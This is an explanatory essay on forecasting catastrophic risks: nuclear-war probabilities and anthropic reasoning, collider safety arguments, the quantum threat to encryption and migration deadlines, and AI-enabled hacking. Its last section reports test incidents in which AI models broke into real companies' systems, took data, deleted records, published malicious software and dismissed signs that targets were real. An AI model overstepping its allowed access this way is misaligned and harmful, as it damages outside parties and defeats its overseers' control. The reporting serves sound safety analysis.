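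The two answers differ because the first updates the estimate after each year without nuclear war. If next year passes without one, the chance for the following year falls to 1/84, and after 99 more such years it is 1/182. Suppose the true rate is equally likely to be 2% or 0.2% a year, an average of 1.1%. Using the average rate throughout gives a 67% chance of nuclear war over a century. Using each rate separately gives 87% and 18%, which average to 52%. This is lower because at the high rate a first war has probably happened before the late decades, so those years add little to the total, while at the low rate there is a good chance of no war at all. Since nobody knows the true rate, 55% is the more consistent answer.

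Both figures also depend heavily on the starting assumption. Treating every p as equally likely implies an even chance, in August 1945, of another wartime use within a year. A common alternative, the Jeffreys prior, puts more initial weight near 0 and 1. It gives 0.6% for the next year and 33% for the century.

The 81 years without nuclear war are strong evidence against a high yearly probability. At 10% a year, the chance of going that long without one would be about 1 in 5,000. But the record is only weak evidence for 0.1% a year over 1%, because it is only about twice as likely at the lower rate.

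### Unequal years and near misses

The years are not independent or equally risky, although Laplace's rule assumes they are both. Until 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, so a nuclear exchange was impossible. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably carried more than 10% of all the risk since 1955, although it made up only about 0.13% of that period. Dangerous years also come in runs, because a war or a hostile government can last several years. The 81 years therefore provide less information than 81 independent trials would.

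New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026, after Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the more worried participants cited weakening arms control as one of their reasons. They knew when the treaty was due to end, so its expiry alone is little reason to raise their estimates. But the record from years with such treaties may be a less reliable guide to years without them.

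Near misses can supply some of the missing information. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss in which heads means war. All the tosses have come up tails, but in 1962 the coin teetered on its edge first. He also cites the Concorde airliner, which had no fatal crashes until July 2000, when a burst tyre ruptured a fuel tank and started a fire. Counting only crashes would have missed the danger, but Concorde's tyres had already been failing at least ten times as often as those of slower airliners, and more than 10% of the failures had punctured a fuel tank.

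One way to estimate the yearly probability of nuclear war is to multiply the number of near misses per year by the chance that one leads to war. Finding more near misses raises their frequency, but each one that ended safely is also evidence that the chance of war is low. If there had been ten crises with the one-in-three chance of war that Kennedy gave for the Cuban missile crisis, the chance of surviving all ten would be under 2%. A long list of near misses can therefore mean either that the world has been very lucky or that most of them were less close to war than they look.

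The list is also incomplete. The story of the nuclear torpedoes came out 40 years after the crisis, and governments still keep other incidents secret. Andrew Bennett, who studies close calls, says a fuller list could help establish a lower bound on the risk, but that case studies like his cannot give precise estimates. Somebody still has to judge how likely each incident was to end in war. Spencer Graves, who has proposed a method for doing this, tells critics of such speculation that refusing to speculate amounts to treating the probability as negligible.

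### Whether survivors can trust a clean record

If a nuclear war would kill everyone, the fact that none has happened could be misleading evidence about the risk. Anyone alive to check the record would find no such war, however high the risk had been. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) raise this problem in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* for disasters that would destroy the Earth or everything living on it.

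Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, put numbers on it. Let P be the probability of a catastrophe in some past period, and Q the probability that people survive it. For people alive afterwards, the probability that the catastrophe happened is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ).

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, the answer is 1 in 11. Survivors who estimated the danger from their own history, without correcting for the fact that they survived, would then underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The possible error grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the absence of past catastrophes gives no confidence about events that would certainly kill everyone.

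Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that this is a mistake, because survival is evidence of low risk. If a Martian, safe from every disaster on Earth, watched life there survive for thousands of generations, it could reasonably conclude that fatal disasters on Earth are rare. A human who knows the same history has the same evidence and should be able to draw the same conclusion, even though the human could not have observed the alternative. The formula above shows what survivors tend to see if the true risk is P. Inferring the risk from the record also requires accounting for how unlikely survival was if the risk was high, and in Thomas's model the two effects cancel out.

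This is persuasive, but it relies on a disputed view of how people should reason when they might have been someone else. The dispute matters most for records of human extinction, where Q is zero by definition. Ord uses such a record when he argues from humanity's survival through 2,000 centuries of natural hazards.

For nuclear war the problem is small on either view, because many wars would leave plenty of people to record them. If there is a 90% chance that somebody survives to count the years, the formula implies an underestimate of at most about 11%. The estimates in the table differ from one another by far more than that.

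### Evidence from cosmic rays

Particle colliders are a purer case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened near New York in 2000, some people feared that it might cause a disaster that would leave no survivors. One fear was that it would destroy the Earth by making a black hole or a "strangelet", a hypothetical particle that converts ordinary matter into more of its own kind. Another was vacuum decay, in which a bubble of altered space would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

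Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been colliding with planets and stars for billions of years, often at higher energies than any collider can reach. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays with enough energy to match collisions in the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, have struck the Earth more than 3 × 10²² times. That is equivalent to running the LHC's whole planned programme about 100,000 times.

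The observer-selection objection applies only to the Earth's own survival, because people on Earth could still have noticed if a cosmic ray had turned Mars into a black hole. Tegmark and Bostrom note that the planets from Mercury to Neptune are still intact, as are stars more than 10 billion years old.

The comparison needs care because a particle created by a cosmic ray would usually be moving very fast and might pass straight through a planet, while a collider could make a slow one that stayed. Physicists looked for stars dense enough to trap the fast ones. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the strong magnetic fields of neutron stars could slow the cosmic rays too much for a fair test. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano found eight white dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, with the right mass, age and magnetic field for the test.

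Vacuum decay is harder to rule out in this way, because nobody would see the bubble coming. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the date of the Earth's formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If such bubbles were common, most observers would live on planets that formed much earlier, before a bubble had reached them. From this they calculated, with 99.9% confidence, that such natural catastrophes strike a given place less than once per billion years. An earlier safety report suggested that cosmic rays would cause these disasters at least 1,000 times as often as colliders. Dividing by 1,000 gave a yearly risk from colliders below 10⁻¹², or one in a trillion.

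Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* that the argument works only for disasters that would also have stopped planets from forming. A black hole that passed before the solar system existed would probably not have stayed around to prevent its formation. His objection seems right for black holes and strangelets, but not for vacuum decay, which would prevent later planets from forming. The surviving planets and stars already give evidence about black holes and strangelets. Kent also noted that more cautious assumptions reduce the factor of 1,000 to 10, which would raise the limit to 10⁻¹⁰.

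A figure as small as one in a trillion is only as reliable as the argument behind it. *Probing the Improbable* (2008) points out that RHIC had run for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed the selection problem in its safety report. If a safety argument has even a one in a million chance of containing a serious mistake, the risk from that possibility could easily be larger than the calculated risk.

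Forecasters have no evidence about nuclear war comparable to the white dwarfs, such as a record of other planets where rival governments have kept nuclear weapons for billions of years. They have only one short history, in which conditions kept changing. Tegmark and Bostrom explicitly exclude nuclear war from their limit.

### How 1% a year can be both "not imminent" and "urgent"

At Hellman's estimate of 1% a year, the chance of a major nuclear war in the next month is less than 0.1%. Someone who says that war is not imminent, meaning that it probably won't happen soon, is right, and could repeat the claim every January and expect to be right 99 times out of 100.

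At the same rate, a child born today has a 57% chance of living through a nuclear war within 85 years. Halving the rate now would lower the risk over the next century from 63% to 39%, but halving it in 20 years would lower the risk only to 45%, because the higher rate would apply until then.

Governments need years to negotiate a treaty or change how they control their weapons, but the last warning of a nuclear war may come half an hour before the missiles or not at all. Waiting for a clearer warning is therefore a poor plan, even if the war is probably decades away.

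The case for acting does not require a rate as high as 1%. At the superforecasters' 0.05% a year, the child's lifetime risk is about 4%. Each such event would kill at least 10 million people, so the average would be at least 5,000 deaths a year. The 0.05% rate is also 500 times Hellman's maximum rate of catastrophic failure for a modern nuclear power plant.

Urgency also depends on whether action would reduce the risk. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought six practical measures together would halve the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 2045. One of the two most popular was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, which the median expert expected to cut the risk by a quarter. The same experts gave governments only a 15% chance of setting it up.

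## Quantum computers and encryption: acting before the machine exists

A quantum computer powerful enough to break the internet's main forms of encryption does not exist yet, but anyone who expects to have one can copy encrypted messages today and keep them to decrypt later. People who wait for the machine before changing their encryption will therefore be too late to protect some of their secrets.

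### What a quantum computer would break

Browsers, banks and messaging apps rely on public-key cryptography, in which each party has a public key that anyone may see and a private key that it keeps secret. In RSA, the public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers. Multiplying the primes is easy, but nobody has publicly shown a practical way to recover them from a product 2,048 bits long (about 617 digits). In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a number d, and the public key is the sum of d copies of a fixed point on a curve. The best general method of recovering d on an ordinary computer takes about 2^(b/2) steps for a b-bit key (Dallaire-Demers, Doyle and Foo, *Brace for impact*, 2025). For the usual 256 bits, that is 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸ steps.

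In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large quantum computer could solve both problems efficiently. His method of factoring looks for a repeating cycle. To factor 15, for example, one can divide the powers of 7 (7, 49, 343, 2,401 and so on) by 15. The remainders are 7, 4, 13, 1 and then 7 again, so the cycle has four steps. The remainder halfway through is 4, and the numbers on either side of it, 3 and 5, are the factors of 15. Larger numbers need a little more arithmetic at the end, and some starting numbers fail, but the hard part is finding the length of the cycle. The cycle for a 2,048-bit number is far too long for an ordinary computer to work through. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold a combination of 0 and 1. It can process all the powers together and make them interfere to reveal the cycle's length.

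Ciphers such as AES, in which both sides share one secret key, would lose some strength, which longer keys make up for. But two computers that have never been in contact usually need RSA or elliptic curves to agree on the shared key. Computers also use these methods for digital signatures, which prove that a website or software update is genuine.

An attacker who gets a quantum computer that can break today's encryption in 2040 can read a message copied in 2026, but cannot use a forged signature to install fake software in 2026. A signature therefore only has to be safe for as long as somebody relies on it.

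### Mosca's inequality

Security engineers use the term "harvest now, decrypt later" for copying encrypted data and storing it until it can be decrypted. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already doing this. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies knows how much data the adversaries have stored.

Mosca (2015), in *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, argued that organisations must replace vulnerable encryption before large quantum computers exist, and sooner still if their data have to stay secret for a long time. Mosca's inequality puts this as a sum. An organisation should worry if

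X + Y > Z

- X is the number of years its data must stay secret.
- Y is the number of years it needs to migrate, meaning to replace its encryption.
- Z is the number of years until someone has the machine.

Y is a lead time, and X is what the copying of data adds to it.

Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for 10 years (X) and the hospital needs 7 years to migrate (Y), so X + Y is 17. If the machine arrives in 15 years, the hospital is two years late, and records it sends in the last two years of the migration will become readable before their 10 years are up. If the machine arrives in 8 years, even switching today would not be enough, because someone may already have copied a record that the hospital sent a year ago and that must stay secret for 9 more years.

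Nobody knows Z, the time until a quantum computer can break today's public-key encryption, so it is better to estimate the probability that one will exist by a given date. For the *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*, Mosca and Piani (2025) surveyed 26 experts on behalf of the Global Risk Institute in Canada. The experts' answers imply a 28–49% chance of such a machine within 10 years and a 51–70% chance within 15.

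| When the hospital sends the record | Must stay secret until | Chance that a machine exists by then |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 years from now | 28–49% |
| In 5 years | 15 years from now | 51–70% |
| In 7 years, just before the switch | 17 years from now | About 58–76% |

The last row assumes that the hazard rate between years 10 and 15 continues for two more years. That rate is about 8–11% a year, compared with an average of 3–7% a year over the first decade, so the experts expect the annual risk to rise. The machine is more likely than not to arrive too soon for some of the hospital's records. A single value of Z would not show how that chance differs between a record sent today and one sent in 2033.

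The risk to any particular record is lower than these percentages, because someone must have copied it and must consider it worth decrypting. Early machines might also be slow. If breaking each RSA key took five days, as in one recent estimate, a machine could break about 70 keys a year, and its owner would probably start with keys used by diplomats and weapons designers.

Mosca, who co-wrote the survey, is chief executive of evolutionQ, a company that specialises in protection against quantum attacks, and his co-author also works there. They conclude that organisations should act immediately, which is also good for their business. The estimates come from the 26 experts, but people who work on quantum computers may be too optimistic about their own field. Halving the figures would still leave a 14–25% chance within ten years, which is a high risk for anyone whose secrets must last that long.

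For signatures, X is usually zero, so the comparison is between Y and Z. Hardware can be an exception because many devices check new software against a key fixed at the factory, and the NSA warns that such keys may be difficult or impossible to update. If such a device will stay in service for 15 years, those years count toward X, just as years of secrecy do.

### From 20 million qubits to under a million

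Z depends partly on how big the machine has to be. Even a good qubit fails about once in a thousand operations, and factoring a 2,048-bit number takes billions of operations. Engineers therefore plan to store each unit of information in a logical qubit, a group of hundreds or thousands of physical qubits that share the information and together can detect and correct errors.

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025), Gidney lowered the estimate to under a million qubits, with a running time of less than a week. Both estimates assume that the qubits sit on a flat grid, each linked only to its neighbours, with an error rate of 0.1% and a round of error checking every microsecond.

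The 2019 method used a little over 6,000 logical qubits. Many people had assumed that factoring an n-bit number took at least n of them, until three researchers found a way around this limit in 2024. Their version needed about 2 trillion of the most expensive operations, against 3 billion in 2019. Gidney brought that down to 6.5 billion, with only about 1,400 logical qubits. He then counted the physical ones:

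- At the busiest moment, 1,280 logical qubits sit in dense storage at 430 physical qubits each, which makes 550,400.
- Another 131 are in active use and need 1,352 each, or 177,112.
- The area that does the computing takes 170,352.

The total is 897,864, which Gidney rounds up to a million. At normal density throughout, the total would be about 2.1 million, so the denser storage, a recent improvement in error correction, cuts it by more than half.

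Part of the gain comes from running a smaller machine for longer. The attack needs about nine runs of about 12 hours each, plus a few repeats for runs that fail, so it takes five days. Total qubit-hours (qubits multiplied by hours) fell by only a third, from 160 million in 2019 to about 107 million in 2025. But engineers struggle to increase the number of qubits, and an intelligence agency can wait five days, so the lower qubit count matters for when the attack could become possible.

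Longer RSA keys would not delay a quantum attack much either. Going from 2,048 to 4,096 bits roughly doubles the logical qubits the attack needs and multiplies the operations by six.

Gidney saw no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing his assumptions about hardware. Estimates below 100,000 qubits appeared in 2026, but they assume a machine that is harder to build, with links between distant qubits.

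Elliptic curve cryptography looks easier to break than RSA because its keys are much shorter. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a quantum computer with fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, nearly 20 times fewer than earlier estimates, could break a 256-bit key in minutes. The team, mostly from Google, kept the details of the attack secret but published a mathematical proof that they have a circuit of the stated size. People who judge the danger from published research may therefore see less of the progress from now on.

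| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week | The same |
| Lowest estimates, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Varies | Links between distant qubits |
| Babbush and colleagues, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |

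Babbush and colleagues count more than 1.7 million bitcoins in an old format that leaves the public key visible. Many of the owners have lost their private keys or abandoned their coins. Nobody can migrate those coins to a safer format, so Y is infinite for them.

Existing machines fall far short of all these numbers. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits, and Gidney's design needs about 8,500 times as many. *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025*, published by the internet company Cloudflare that October, gives 15 as the largest number a quantum computer had factored without cheating. When Dallaire-Demers and colleagues wrote, no group had run Shor's full method on even a toy version of the elliptic curves in common use. They still expect a machine that can break the 256-bit version between 2027 and 2033, if hardware develops as they assume. That condition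 is far from certain. Estimates of the qubits required could also rise again, as estimates of uranium's critical mass did after 1940, if engineers cannot keep errors at 0.1% across a million qubits.

### Deadlines that assume fast progress

Gidney does not expect a large enough machine by 2030. He still supports a draft plan from NIST, the US standards institute, to discourage vulnerable systems after 2030 and forbid them after 2035, because "I prefer security to not be contingent on progress being slow". If hardware develops slowly, organisations that follow the plan will have spent money some years before they had to. That is a smaller loss than they would face if they waited and hardware developed quickly, because they cannot take back data that others have copied.

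Deadlines for migrating to quantum-resistant encryption moved up in 2026. Google set a target of 2029 for its own migration. The federal government had been aiming for 2035, but CyberScoop reported that officials were considering a faster schedule because of data harvesting and recent advances in quantum computing. In June, President Trump signed an executive order requiring critical federal systems to migrate by the end of 2030, according to AFCEA, a military communications association.

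The detailed rules are more gradual than that headline date. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the most important systems must move to post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. Other systems have until 2035. Changing key agreement first makes sense under Mosca's inequality, because copying data today threatens only the secrecy of messages.

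Organisations are moving to post-quantum cryptography, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that quantum computers are not known to solve efficiently. NIST's main standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA, for digital signatures. Both are based on problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions.

Part of the switch to post-quantum cryptography has gone quickly. By December 2026, 73% of browser connections to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption, according to IBTimes UK's *'Do Not Ignore This'* (2026). Eavesdroppers who copy that traffic would gain much less from a future quantum computer. But the same connections still used older digital signatures to check that a website is genuine.

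### AI finds weaknesses before the quantum computer arrives

Mosca's Z is the time until a quantum computer can break current encryption, but encryption can also fail because somebody finds a better mathematical attack. AI systems began finding such attacks in 2026.

In July, Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a candidate for a post-quantum signature standard that had survived two years of expert review. The work took the model about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000, with occasional guidance from a researcher who was not an expert in lattice cryptography. For HAWK's smallest key size, the attack reduced the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. The attack remained impractical against larger keys, and nobody was using HAWK yet. HAWK's designers withdrew it from the competition, according to the security company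 Keyfactor.

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results from unreleased Claude models. One describes a quantum attack on some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The number of operations it needs grows more slowly with key size than in earlier attacks, but it becomes faster than them only for keys much larger than anyone uses. At the sizes in use, it is far slower than the earlier attacks, which are themselves impractical. A review group of 21 outside cryptographers estimated that using it against today's encryption would take a number of operations at least 302 digits long, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). By comparison, Gidney's attack on RSA needs about 6.5 billion of its most demanding operations, a ten-digit number.

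Anthropic said that the result nevertheless lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices, the more efficient kind that both standards use. The other three papers raised its confidence in the slower, unstructured kind. The reviewers thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack, but still recommended continuing the migration because delay would prolong reliance on systems that a much smaller quantum computer could break. *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints their statement.

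### Two messages on 2 December

Two days later the NSA told the operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. It said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some of the cryptography now in use, and it described the threat to systems that protect sensitive information as significant. On the same day the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that they had concluded the recent advances did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat".

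On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic explained that the warning concerned weaknesses that researchers at both companies had separately found in the mathematics of cryptography that protects the internet today. Many people had mistakenly connected it with Anthropic's lattice papers, which had come out that Monday. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies did not say which systems are affected or how they found the flaws.

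The two government messages don't contradict each other, because they are about different groups of people. The joint statement covers everyone, and a threat that is immediate for only a few people is not "immediate and widespread". *Die Kurve, die keiner nennt* (2026), a German blog post, quotes an assessment by cryptographers at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They had no inside information, but they thought well-equipped states might pose an "immediate but narrow threat" to valuable targets. The NSA's advisory was for the owners of such targets.

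The messages also concern different dates, since the joint statement assesses the danger now and the advisory says when to start work. MeriTalk notes that military equipment bought next year without post-quantum protection may need expensive replacement later. A buyer with a long lead time may therefore need to decide soon, even if nobody can attack the equipment for years. The joint statement itself called for faster upgrades and predicted that criminals and hostile states would gain access to similar AI.

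The companies that knew the most acted quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic had expected to finish their own migrations in several years, but moved the date up to the first half of 2027. Cloudflare moved its target from 2029 to 2027 after a private briefing. All three stand to gain from the alarm because it advertises their AI models or security services, but rebuilding their own systems is expensive, so their concern is more credible than if they had only issued a press release.

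On 3 December Google announced that its Chrome browser would stop trusting certificate authorities, the organisations that vouch for websites, if they use keys on an elliptic curve called P-256. The deadline in Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* is 15 March 2027, just over three months later. The replacement keys can be RSA or a larger elliptic curve, but a quantum computer would break those too, so the deadline makes little sense as a defence against quantum computers alone. Google did not give a reason, but the deadline looks like a precaution against an attack with ordinary computers.

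No one has publicly shown such an attack. Several cryptographers guessed that the secret discoveries concern P-256. But Nadim Kobeissi, who runs a cryptography consultancy, told Reuters that nothing in the browser makers' announcements indicates they believe a practical break exists today (CNA, *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*).

Chrome's deadline also shows how much Y, the migration time, varies. Hurst (2026) calculates in *Why your CA is about to have a busy December* that about one in four unexpired web certificates depends on a P-256 authority. Nearly all of these certificates would expire before March anyway, and most site owners will get a suitable replacement automatically. Their migration takes months and little effort, while migrating a weapon with a key built into its hardware may require replacing the weapon.

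If mathematics can break a code before a quantum computer does, the date that matters is whichever comes first. Take the low end of the survey, a 28% chance of the machine within ten years, and suppose there is also an independent 2% chance each year that someone finds a practical attack with ordinary computers. The probability that the code fails within ten years is then

1 − 0.72 × exp(−0.2) = 41%.

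The 2% is only an illustration. The survey covered only quantum computers, but Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, thinks AI could force the change first, as Nolan (2026) reports in *‘This isn’t over’*.

### The case for waiting

People who doubt the urgency can point out that estimates of how many qubits are needed fell on paper, while the largest number factored by a quantum computer remained 15. Nobody has solved the engineering problem of increasing the number of qubits a thousandfold, and earlier forecasts for difficult technologies, such as fusion power, were decades too early.

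Cloudflare agrees that quantum computers are still unimpressive at factoring, but says it would be a big mistake to ignore them until they beat ordinary computers at it. Most of the difficulty lies in making good logical qubits. Once engineers can make and connect enough of them to factor numbers of moderate size, 2,048 bits is not that much further. Cloudflare says that even by conservative estimates, quantum computers would break RSA-2048 less than three years after overtaking ordinary computers at factoring. An organisation that waited for them to overtake before starting a seven-year migration would finish more than four years after RSA-2048 was broken. The doubters may well be right about the hardware, but organisations that need years to migrate cannot wait until the doubters are proved wrong.

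Their stronger objection is that the replacements are less tested. Mathematicians have had since the 1970s to attack RSA, whereas the replacements are newer and some have failed badly. SIKE reached a late stage of NIST's competition before researchers broke it completely in an hour on a laptop, and HAWK lasted two years. The new schemes also use more computing power and bandwidth than elliptic curves, which is a particular problem for cryptocurrencies because their users have to agree on any change. An organisation that migrates early might have to pay for a second migration.

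Several events have raised doubts about the security of lattice-based encryption. In 2024 a researcher announced a quantum attack on lattices, but reviewers quickly found a fatal mistake, as *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* (2024) recounts. In July 2026 Daniel Simon, an early contributor to quantum computing, described another attack, and about two weeks later three researchers proved that his approach could not work. But a post on the cr.yp.to blog (2026) had warned a month earlier that the security of structured lattices was eroding. In theory, quantum attacks had already broken some well-known systems built on them, and defenders kept narrowing their claims about which versions were safe. Anthropic's November result fits that pattern, although the attack is far from practical.

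The usual answer is a hybrid, which combines an old scheme with a new one so that an attacker has to break both. If the old scheme had a 50% chance of failing within the period that matters and the new one had an independent 10% chance, the hybrid would have a 5% chance of failing. Even if the new scheme turned out to be worthless, the data would be no less safe than before. Hybrids take more computing resources to run, and once a quantum computer has broken the old scheme, only the new one protects the data. But they remove most of the reason to delay protecting secrets, because even an imperfect lattice scheme makes data copied today harder to read.

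The case for waiting is stronger for signatures, at least in software that engineers can update easily. A signature only has to be unforgeable when it is checked, and better schemes may appear. One alternative to lattices uses hash functions, which scramble data in a way that is hard to reverse. Cryptographers trust hash-based signatures more than lattice-based ones, but they are much larger.

The reviewers of Anthropic's papers also want organisations to design systems so that engineers can quickly replace one scheme with another. This shortens Y for the next migration too, whether the threat comes from a quantum computer or a mathematical discovery. Homeland Security News Wire's *Anthropic’s Infeasible Attack Is No Reason to Delay Quantum-Resistant Encryption* warns that executives may read headlines about weaknesses in the new standards and put off the work again. They would then keep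 using RSA and elliptic curves, which have the larger known weakness, while other people continue to copy their data.

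## AI-enabled cyberattack: from forecast to incident

AI models that can break into computer systems already exist, whereas nobody has a quantum computer that can break the internet's encryption. In 2024 and 2025, officials published forecasts of AI's hacking ability that gave dates, and enough has happened since to check them.

Most break-ins exploit a flaw, a mistake in software or in how someone has set it up. An attacker has to find the flaw and then develop an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. Defenders close the flaw with a patch, a correction to the software. A flaw that attackers discover first is called a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to fix it. AI can help find flaws, develop exploits and write patches.

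### What British officials expected

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a two-year forecast, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*. NCSC judged it almost certain that AI would make attacks more numerous and more damaging. It expected AI to help attackers mainly in deceiving people, for example with convincing fake emails, and unskilled criminals to benefit most. Finding flaws and writing exploits would still depend on human experts in the near term, and more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025. The forecast assumed no significant breakthrough in AI, and NCSC warned that one could change the outlook for zero-days.

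In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, dated May 2025, NCSC expected the most important development to be AI that helps people find and exploit flaws. It thought skilled attackers would very probably use AI to get better at zero-days. But it called fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027", because skilled people would still have to take part. On the British government's probability scale, "unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%.

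The *International AI Safety Report*, a yearly review by an international group of scientists, changed similarly. According to Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos*, the 2025 edition treated AI cyber risk as largely hypothetical, while the 2026 edition covered real incidents, including partly autonomous attacks by state-level groups.

### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its Project Glasswing programme let selected organisations use the model to repair their own software first. The first group included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

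Some people suspected a publicity stunt. Marcus quotes one sceptic who said the announcement "smells overhyped" because outsiders could not test the model and it was unclear how much humans had helped (*What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*). Rob Wiblin, a podcast host whose organisation had released an alarmed video about the model, later put the chance that its abilities had been overstated at 50/50 (*Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*).

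*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the public evidence on exploiting flaws separately from the evidence on finding them. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen tests into one index. Scores had risen along a roughly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that line, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had thought the two models were equal, partly because they relied on results from an early version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

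The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Reports of serious flaws from 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million of free usage to Project Glasswing, so organisations were also searching much harder. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, tried Mythos Preview after several AI scanners had reportedly already examined the code. The model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than earlier tools. This is weak evidence about ordinary software, because curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find. Mozilla, however, rated the model as highly as elite human researchers.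 Epoch concluded that the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear, although fewer false alarms would save defenders a lot of work.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also ran Mythos Preview against simulated networks. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI called the model a step up in a field that was already improving fast. The model completed one simulated attack, which no other model had completed, in three of ten attempts. But AISI could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, as the journalist Tom Quinn reported.

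### Models that entered real systems during tests

Between July and September 2026, four AI companies and AISI disclosed that models had attacked real outside systems during security tests. The testers had asked the models to break into practice targets. In the cases that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI described, the testers had also switched off some of the safeguards that public versions have.

The most extensive break-in was at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models ran code on dozens of Hugging Face servers in July, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. The models also copied private test data to a public page. Inside OpenAI, they caused an outage of a software service and gained control of a research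 cluster. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data or its products.

No person had told the models to attack Hugging Face. They were looking for answers to 898 test tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, and they used several previously unknown flaws. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

Anthropic then searched its own records and reported three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It found a fourth in August. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 reached a company's database, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5, a slightly stronger successor to Mythos Preview, published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. One of these was at a security company, and the model then entered that company's database. An internal research model broke into a third company's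 application and stopped when it concluded that the target was real. The first three cases required only basic techniques.

Anthropic's instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a set-up mistake had left them connected. In July the company described this as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. It revised this view in September because the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that the systems were real. When researchers recreated the problem in a simulation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is still alarming.

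Meta and Google had similar incidents. Meta said one of its models had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). The news site The Information reported that the model had altered that company's internal systems. Google's Gemini entered the systems of three companies, and Google says the model stopped each time (TechCentral.ie's *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*).

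The eight incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google all happened in tests built or run by one contractor, Irregular. They are therefore poor evidence of how often models break out in general, since a single faulty set-up can produce many incidents. The apparent wave in the summer was also partly a wave of checking. Anthropic's fourth case dated from January, and the company found it seven months later. (Forecasters of mesothelioma faced a similar question about how much of the increase came from doctors recognising more cases.)

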